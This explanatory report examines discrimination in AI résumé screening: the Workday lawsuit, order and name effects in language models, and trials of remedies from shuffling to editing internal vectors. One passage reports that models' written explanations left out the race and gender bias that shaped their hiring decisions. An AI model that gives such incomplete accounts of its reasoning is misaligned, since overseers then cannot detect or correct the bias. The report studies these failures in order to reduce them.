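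Derek Mobley filed the main court case, *Mobley v. Workday*, in 2023 against a company whose software helps employers screen applicants. In May 2025 the court allowed him to invite others to join his age discrimination claim, and more than 15,000 people have done so. According to HR Dive, Judge Rita Lin ruled in March 2026 that federal age discrimination law lets job applicants bring disparate-impact claims.

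Her ruling of 22 June 2026 allowed most of the newer claims to proceed but did not decide whether the software discriminates. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026), in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, explain that California's anti-discrimination law can protect applicants in other states because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs its tools from California. The judge also kept a claim that the software treats signs such as medical leave as stand-ins for disability. She dismissed an Asian American plaintiff's race claim because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it.

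Workday denies that it does. It told Insurance Journal (*Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026) that its technology considers only job qualifications and not traits such as race or age. This can't settle a disparate-impact claim, because a tool can produce racial gaps without receiving anyone's race, as the pymetrics results show.

*Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class* (Hoff, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to let them sue on behalf of all affected applicants. According to *The Class Action Weekly Wire* (2026), a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris, the plaintiffs' experts found a difference of more than 18 standard deviations in the rejection of Black applicants and more than 15 for women. The court has not yet tested these figures, which measure how certain a gap is rather than how large. With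 the rates in the calculation above, a 1-percentage-point gap would reach 18 standard deviations after about 2.4 million applications.

Workday opposed the request in November. It argues that its customers used the tools in different ways, so the applicants' claims can't all be answered the same way. Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent pas intenter d'action collective* (2026) gives March as the hearing date and describes the three features in dispute. One compares the skills in a CV with those in the job advertisement, another grades how well an application fits the job, and the third searches for past applicants who might suit a new vacancy.

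The European Union's AI Act classes systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk, which brings duties such as formal assessment and continued monitoring. These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

### Why an order effect can pass a group-rate test

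Impact ratios can't detect an order effect that falls evenly on all groups. Suppose that every pair in the earlier calculation is close and contains one candidate from each of two groups. If a group's candidate comes first in a share f of the pairs, the group's selection rate is

0.635f + 0.365(1 − f) = 0.365 + 0.27f

With random order, f is 0.5 for both groups, so both rates are 50% and the ratio is 1, even for a tool that always picked the first-listed candidate and ignored the files. Such a tool would pass the four-fifths rule for each position, for each employer and for all the data together.

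An order effect affects the ratio only if one group tends to come first. In this example, the ratio falls below 0.8 once a group's candidates are first in about 71% of pairs. Alphabetical lists could create this imbalance if the groups' surnames begin with different letters, as could lists in order of arrival if one group tends to apply earlier. An auditor would then see a gap between the groups but could easily mistake it for a name effect.

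Historical selection data of the kind used in New York's audits can reveal an order effect that is equal across groups only if they record each candidate's place in the list. Otherwise, the auditor has to run the same files through the tool again in a different order.

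## Trials of remedies

Auditors find order effects by running the same files in a different order, and most attempts to remove these effects use the same technique. Remedies for name effects hide the name, tell the model to ignore it, or change how the model processes it.

### Random order

One remedy that takes no extra calls to the model is to shuffle the candidates before each prompt. Everyone then has the same chance of getting the favoured place, so nobody loses out repeatedly for having a surname late in the alphabet.

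Shuffling doesn't make any single decision less arbitrary, however. Suppose File A wins with probability a₁ when it comes first and a₂ when it comes second. Before the shuffle, its chance of winning is

(a₁ + a₂) / 2

After the shuffle, a candidate's chance is either a₁ or a₂, and the gap between the two is unchanged. Suppose two candidates are equally good and the one listed first wins 63.5% of the time, as in Rozado's CV experiment. Before the shuffle, each has a 50% chance. The shuffle then gives one of them 63.5% and the other 36.5%. Yin and colleagues write that it "simply randomizes the option that benefits from the bias".

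The employer can lose too. When a model has a fragile preference for one file, the file in the favoured position wins every time at temperature 0. Shuffling the order then gives the other file a 50% chance, the same as choosing at random without reading either.

Shuffling is still worth doing because it takes almost no effort and stops the order from favouring the same people every time. An employer who records the order can also measure its effect.

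### Judging both orders

A stricter method is to run every comparison twice, once in each order, and average the results. At temperature 0, a file's average is 1 if it wins both times, ½ if it wins once and 0 if it never wins. An average of ½ means the winner changed with the order, so the comparison is a tie.

When the order effect is strong, averaging can produce mostly ties. Reversing the list changed GPT-4o-mini's winner in at least 85.6% of the similar pairs that Yin and colleagues tested, so averaging would have decided at most 14.4% of them. Less closely matched files should produce fewer ties.

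A tie shows that the model's choice depended on the order. But the employer still has to choose someone, and leaving tied candidates in their original order would bring the order effect back. The employer could instead draw lots, ask a person to decide or question the model further.

Removing the order effect can also make a name effect more important. At temperature 0, GPT-4o-mini chose women in 54.8% of its comparisons between a man and a woman. In each pair, the woman won both times, the man won both times, or each won once. Pairs with one win each add equally to both totals, so the difference must come from the pairs with a consistent winner:

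share of pairs won twice by the woman − share won twice by the man = 2 × 0.548 − 1 = 9.6 points

Yin and colleagues report that nearly all the candidates who won from the unfavoured position were women. Averaging would therefore have left few decided pairs, nearly all won by women. Better qualifications can't explain this, because every résumé appeared under both men's and women's names. An employer who trusted only the consistent winners would have removed most of the order effect but not the gender effect.

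Yin and colleagues also suggest using the order effect as a signal. The models' preference shifted from first to last place as the files got weaker, so a strong preference for first place might indicate that both candidates are good. A strong order effect in either direction could prompt a human review.

Using disagreement between the two orders to flag files for review is safer than treating a preference for first place as a sign of quality. The shift in preference came at different levels of quality in different models, so an employer would need to calibrate the signal for each model and job with files of known quality. A disagreement between the two orders is a reason for review whatever its direction.

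### Repeated sampling at a higher temperature

Yin and colleagues propose breaking some of the ties by repeating the comparison in both orders at temperature 1, where a fragile preference can show up in the share of wins. That share also indicates how strong the preference is, so a file that wins 80% of the time has a clearer lead than one that wins 60%.

Their own search took 600 calls per pair of résumés, 150 for each combination of order and name, and found a preference in five of the 12 pairs. The order effect remained at temperature 1, so sampling in only one order would not have worked.

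How many calls would an employer need? If the model prefers one file with probability q, the number of answers that gives an 80% chance of detecting the preference at the 5% level is approximately

n = 2.8² × 0.25 / (q − 0.5)²

Detecting a preference of 66% to 34%, the widest margin in the tests, takes 77 answers. A preference of 57% to 43% takes 400, and the narrowest, 54% to 46%, takes 1,225. These figures treat every answer as an independent draw with the same odds. A strong order effect makes the total somewhat more predictable, so fewer answers may be enough.

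Ten samples in each order give only 20 answers per pair. If the true preference for one file is 57%, that file gets a majority of the answers about two-thirds of the time, ties about one time in seven, and loses about one time in five.

Even this modest number becomes expensive with a long list of applicants. Comparing 100 candidates in all pairs, in both orders, with ten samples each takes

(100 × 99 / 2) × 2 × 10 = 99,000 calls

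The next table compares this with other ways of judging 100 candidates. It assumes a 500-token job posting and 800-token résumés, and ignores the short instructions and answers.

| Method | Calls | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|
| One list, one order | 1 | 80,500 |
| Each file scored once | 100 | 130,000 |
| One list, 20 random orders | 20 | 1.6 million |
| All pairs, one order | 4,950 | 10.4 million |
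| All pairs, both orders | 9,900 | 20.8 million |
| All pairs, both orders, ten samples each | 99,000 | 207.9 million |

At a hypothetical price of $1 per million tokens, the last method costs about $208 per vacancy, while scoring each file once costs 13 cents. Some services return several samples for one prompt, which would reduce the difference. The more expensive method produces a ranking that is more reliable than any single comparison in it, because each candidate appears in 1,980 answers.

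An employer could avoid most of the calls by comparing only the highest-scoring candidates. Scoring all 100 files once and then comparing every pair among the best ten, ten times in each order, takes 100 + 900 = 1,000 calls. Yin and colleagues did not test this combination, and it would miss any good candidate whom the first round had scored too low.

Sampling also has limits that more samples can't fix. If the model picks the same position nearly every time even at temperature 1, the two files still come out equal. And the method recovers the model's own preference, which may be wrong or may be a preference for the name on the file, such as Claude 3 Haiku's preference for Christopher Taylor.

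### Reading and correcting the probabilities

A model calculates the probability of each option every time it answers. An employer who can see those probabilities can get them with one call in each order, instead of estimating them from hundreds of samples.

Models trained to follow instructions may answer with a sentence such as "I believe the answer is C". Du and Liu cite research showing that the label with the highest probability at the start of the answer often isn't the one the model goes on to give, and that the written answers were less sensitive to a change in order. Restricting the model to a single label should reduce the mismatch, but an employer would need to check that the probabilities match the model's choices.

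With access to the probabilities, software can also try to subtract a known preference. Du and Liu describe PriDe, a method by Zheng and colleagues that estimates how much a model favours each answer label and removes that preference. Suppose that, over many balanced pairs, a model gives label A an average probability of 60% and label B 40%. For a new pair, it gives A 55% and B 45%. Dividing each figure by the label's average gives

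A: 0.55 / 0.60 = 0.92

B: 0.45 / 0.40 = 1.13

Candidate B now comes out ahead, because A's lead was smaller than the label usually produces. (This is a simplified version of the calculation.)

Using the same arithmetic to correct for position would be risky because it assumes that the preference is roughly constant. The models that Yin and colleagues tested favoured different positions depending on how good the résumés were. A correction estimated on strong résumés would penalise the first candidate. If both résumés were weak, the first candidate would already be at a disadvantage, and the correction would make the order effect worse.

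### Combining rankings of a long list

Comparing pairs becomes impractical for large pools, so researchers have also tried to fix list ranking. Hou and colleagues, whose work Du and Liu describe, found that language models were more likely to recommend an item when it appeared early in the prompt. To correct for this, they gave the model the same list several times in different random orders and merged the rankings. For example, a candidate who comes 2nd, 9th and 4th in three runs has an average place of 5.

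Merging the rankings from several shuffled lists reduces the influence of any one order. If a candidate's random position in the list typically shifts their rank by six places, averaging over m shuffles reduces the typical shift to 6/√m places, which is three places after four shuffles and one place after 36. However, the items in those tests had very short descriptions, and ranking full résumés is harder.

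A few random shuffles may not be enough when a model picks mostly from the first fifth of a list, as Llama 3.1 8B did with 160 diagnoses. Over m shuffles, a candidate has a 0.8ᵐ chance of never appearing in the first fifth, which is 51% for three shuffles and 11% for ten. A planned rotation is more efficient because five calls can put every candidate in each fifth of the list once. The software would divide the list into five blocks and move the last block to the front after each call. Shuffling within the blocks would keep the same candidates from always being next to each other.

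Du and Liu changed the model itself. Their system, L3TR, ranks a whole list of candidates for one vacancy. In an ordinary prompt, the last résumé is thousands of tokens away from the job posting, and connections between pieces of text tend to weaken with distance. L3TR uses "local" position numbers to counteract this. It also changes which blocks of text the model can connect, so that the model can relate each résumé to both the posting and other résumés.

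L3TR also samples different labels during training to prepare the model for lists of other lengths. A model trained only on lists of ten would have no practice with the label for candidate 11. The system derives a ranking from the answers the model could give, instead of making the model write one out.

On two real-world datasets, L3TR consistently ranked candidates better than existing systems. Du and Liu also measured position bias and token bias separately and added a correction that requires no further training. They say the results show that the correction is important, which suggests that the redesign alone did not remove the biases. These changes require access to the model's internal workings and a set of past matches to train it on, so an employer can't apply them to a commercial chatbot.

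### Scoring files one at a time

All these methods try to repair a comparison. Scoring each file in a separate prompt avoids the comparison altogether, and it is cheap.

Name effects may also shrink, as the preference for women did when Rozado switched from pairs to single CVs. But other audits have found name effects in single-file judgements, so separate prompts aren't a reliable remedy for them.

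The drawback of scoring candidates separately is that good ones may get the same score. If 60 of 100 applicants get a 9 out of 10 and the employer can interview ten, the scores rule out 40 people but don't help the employer choose among the other 60. A scale from 1 to 100 will still produce ties if the model uses only a few of the numbers.

Rozado draws a less favourable conclusion from the same contrast, arguing that separate scores can hide a bias that appears when the model has to choose. If an employer uses separate scores to select finalists and then asks the model to pick between them, the order and name effects can return.

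### Masking the name

Masking removes the name and other signs of group membership before the model sees the file. When Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B", the models chose men and women equally often once he alternated which gender got which label.

Parity was expected, because nothing in the prompt could then indicate anyone's gender. Language models had written the CVs without gender cues, and Rozado had assigned the genders at random. The test shows that the names caused the preference and that labels need as much care as order. It can't show whether masking works on real CVs, where Rozado notes that men and women may describe their experience differently. He also suggests using labels without a natural order, since A usually comes before B.

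In Rozado's experiments on mortgages, promotions and similar decisions, deleting the line that stated each person's gender reduced the preference for women but did not end it, probably because the names remained. He advises masking gender and ethnicity but still monitoring the results for each group, so an employer has to store the group information where the model can't read it.

Masking names removes advantages as well as penalties. Most of the recent models in the audit by Gao and colleagues tended to favour women and candidates with Black names, so masking should slightly lower those groups' selection rates with those models.

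Removing names is also only the beginning. Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, removed gender in five layers:

- names and email addresses
- words such as "salesman" and "waitress"
- hobbies
- other features that predict gender
- the part of the text's numerical representation that carries gender.

They then examined the trade-off between hiding gender and predicting the outcome of an application. The deeper layers create that trade-off because a word that suggests gender can also describe relevant experience. For example, deleting "netball" may do no harm to an accountant's résumé but remove relevant experience from a sports coach's.

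### What the wording still reveals

*Automating inequality?*, a study by Italian and French researchers published in *PNAS* in November 2026, is the largest recent test of this leakage. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), six language models wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, with a randomly assigned gender in each prompt. After the researchers removed direct references to gender, a classifier identified the assigned gender with 81% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing if there were equal numbers of men and women.

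El Comercio's *La IA refleja estereotipos de género al hacer currículos* lists some of the differences in wording. Compared with men's résumés, women's contained:

| Type of term | Difference in women's résumés |
|---|---|
| Language skills | 31.1% more |
| Finding meaning in work | 15.6% more |
| Agreeable personality | 10% more |
| Tasks that don't lead to promotion | 6.5% more |
| Ambitious positions | 5.1% fewer |
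| Physical traits | 19.4% fewer |

None of these differences alone would reveal an applicant's gender. But a classifier can combine many weak clues, and a language model screening the résumé might do the same.

The study does not show that screening models guess gender this well, or that they would treat a guess like a name. If one did both, we can estimate how much of a name effect would survive masking. Suppose the model guesses correctly 81% of the time for men and women alike, and that the original gap is g. The model treats 81% of women as women and 19% as men, and the reverse for men, so the remaining gap is

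0.81g − 0.19g = 0.62g

A 3-point gap would shrink to about 1.9 points.

Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, found similar leakage in German, where masking is harder because many job titles have a masculine and a feminine form. They combined each of 30 real but anonymous profiles from a job-matching company with 40 names, split evenly between men's and women's and between German and Turkish. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and three sizes of Qwen 3 then wrote a résumé for every combination, or 1,200 for each set-up.

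The researchers deleted the names and personal details and made the job titles neutral. *Beraterin*, a female consultant, became *Berater*, and both *Kaufmann* and *Kauffrau* (salesman and saleswoman) became *Kauf-mann/-frau*. They then gave each word in a résumé a weight:

weight = count in the résumé × (log(N / n) + 1)

N is the number of résumés and n is the number that contain the word. With natural logarithms, a word that occurs once in a résumé gets a weight of 1 if it appears in all 1,200 résumés and 5.6 if it appears in only 12. A logistic regression was trained on these weights to predict whether the original name was a man's or a woman's. Its settings reduced the influence of uninformative words to zero, which left a list of the words that helped predict gender.

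The researchers trained the classifier on all versions of 24 profiles and tested it on the other six, so that it could not succeed by recognising a person's career. It could still reliably tell résumés written for men from those written for women, based on subtle differences in how the models used formally neutral synonyms. Signs of Turkish or German background were much weaker.

In both studies, the leak came from the model that wrote the text. The German applicants had identical profiles, so any difference between the men's and women's résumés arose because the model was given the name. Someone who asks a chatbot to write a résumé under their own name may get text that reveals their gender even after the employer removes the name. Leaving the name out of the request and adding it afterwards would avoid this leak. According to Bot Mutiny, giving the model more specific details of education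 and experience reduced some of the differences in the *PNAS* study.

Résumés that applicants write themselves can also contain clues to their gender. *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations* cites evidence that employers infer gender from other signals in a résumé, and that women who use less feminine language in cover letters are less likely to get jobs in male-dominated fields.

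Such clues can affect a model's judgement as well as reveal a person's group. The Singapore résumés of Tan and colleagues contained no names, yet activities and languages associated with different ethnic groups changed how the models rated them. Masking therefore protects better against a preference for particular names than against a preference for other features that distinguish the groups.

### Telling the model not to discriminate

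Adding an instruction to the prompt takes almost no effort, and early results were promising. Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, tested Anthropic's Claude 2 on 70 kinds of yes-or-no decision, including loans and housing. Without any intervention, the model tended to favour women and non-white people in some settings and to disfavour older people. Telling the model that discrimination was illegal, or that it should ignore demographic information, greatly reduced these differences.

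Gaebler and colleagues had less success with GPT-3.5, which kept its preferences despite a similar instruction. The two experiments used different models, files and instructions, so either result could be an exception.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested anti-bias instructions in hiring prompts. The instructions appeared to work in simple prompts. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include: the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Despite the anti-bias instructions, interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black over white candidates and women over men.

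The models included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all since replaced, but the problem with the test applies to other models too. If a short, artificial prompt shows no gap, an instruction added to it has little to correct, and its apparent success doesn't show that it will work in the longer prompt the employer will use. The explanations the models wrote before answering didn't mention the bias, so reading them would not have revealed the failure.

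The *PNAS* study also tested instructions as a remedy. In SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), a collection of expert reactions, Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School says that asking the models to be neutral did almost nothing. Bot Mutiny reports only that the request left much of the bias in place. When the researchers asked the models to favour women, the models overcorrected the scores by more than 20%, compared with an original difference of about 2.7% in the most segregated occupations.

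Candidates scored lower in jobs held mostly by the other gender, so the average gender difference across all jobs was close to zero. In occupations where fewer than 10% of workers are women, a female candidate was 4.8 percentage points less likely to pass the first screening.

Giving the model the same instruction for every occupation is a poor remedy, because telling it to favour women would add to their advantage in some occupations, even if it reduced a penalty in others. Tests of remedies for name effects also need to report each occupation separately, because opposite gaps cancel out in the average.

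### Editing the model's internal representation

Since instructions had failed, Karvonen and Marks tried to remove race and gender inside the model. They first looked for the direction in which the model's internal vectors differ between, for example, men and women, using simple artificial examples. While the model judged a résumé, they then set every candidate to the same neutral point along that direction. If h is the model's vector, u is the direction with a length of 1, and m is the neutral value, the edited vector is

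new h = h − (h · u)u + mu

The product h · u measures how far the vector h extends along the direction u. Subtracting (h · u)u removes that part, and adding mu replaces it with the same amount for everyone.

In an invented example where each vector has two numbers, u is (0.6, 0.8), m is 1, and a résumé under a woman's name produces the vector (5, 0). Then h · u is 3, and the new vector is (5, 0) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8), or (3.8, −1.6). If the same résumé under a man's name produces (4.4, −0.8), h · u is 2 and the new vector is also (3.8, −1.6), so the edit removes the difference between the two. In activation steering, researchers add the same vector to every candidate's vector, which leaves the differences between candidates in place.

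Karvonen and Marks tested this remedy on Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. The gaps usually fell below 1 percentage point and never exceeded 2.5, and the models kept most of their general ability. The remedy also worked when the clue was a college affiliation instead of a name, a clue that masking the name would have missed.

This is the strongest result for any remedy in realistic hiring prompts, but a remaining gap of 2.5 points would still be larger than the 2.1-point racial gap that Kline and colleagues found among large US employers. The method removes only what lies along the chosen directions, and tests by Cyberey and colleagues showed that results can depend heavily on the texts used to find a direction. An employer would therefore need to repeat the test on its own model and files. The method also requires access to the model's internal vectors, which companies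 that sell models as a service generally don't provide.

### The remedies side by side

"Superseded" in the table means that newer versions have replaced all the models named in that row. Costs that depend on the number of candidates are given for 100 candidates.

| Remedy | Effect targeted | Tested on | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | Order | No separate trial; inferred from Yin and colleagues' three small models (superseded) | Equal chances, but each decision still depends on order | No extra calls |
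| Both orders, averaged | Order | Same three models (superseded) | At least 86% of GPT-4o-mini's close pairs would tie | 9,900 calls for all pairs |
| Repeated sampling at temperature 1 | Order | Same three models (superseded) | Found a preference in 5 of 12 close pairs | 99,000 calls with ten samples per order; the trial used 600 calls per pair |
| Merged rankings of shuffled lists | Order | Lists of items with short descriptions | Less dependence on any one order; not tested on résumés | One call per shuffle |
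| L3TR | Order and labels | A specially trained model, two real-world datasets | Better rankings than existing systems | Training data and access to the model |
| Scoring files singly | Order, and names in part | Rozado's 22 models (superseded) | No order effect between files; negligible gender gap; many possible ties | 100 calls |
| Masking with alternated labels | Names | Same 22 models (superseded) | Equal selection of men and women in CVs without other gender cues | A processing step; possible loss of relevant detail |
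| Instruction not to discriminate | Names | Claude 2; later GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and others (superseded) | Worked in simple prompts, failed in realistic ones | Almost none |
| Request for gender neutrality | Stated gender and names | Six models in the *PNAS* study | Much of the bias remained | Almost none |
| Editing internal vectors | Names and other group signals | Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and Mistral 24B (superseded) | Gaps usually under 1 point, at most 2.5 | Access to the model's internals |
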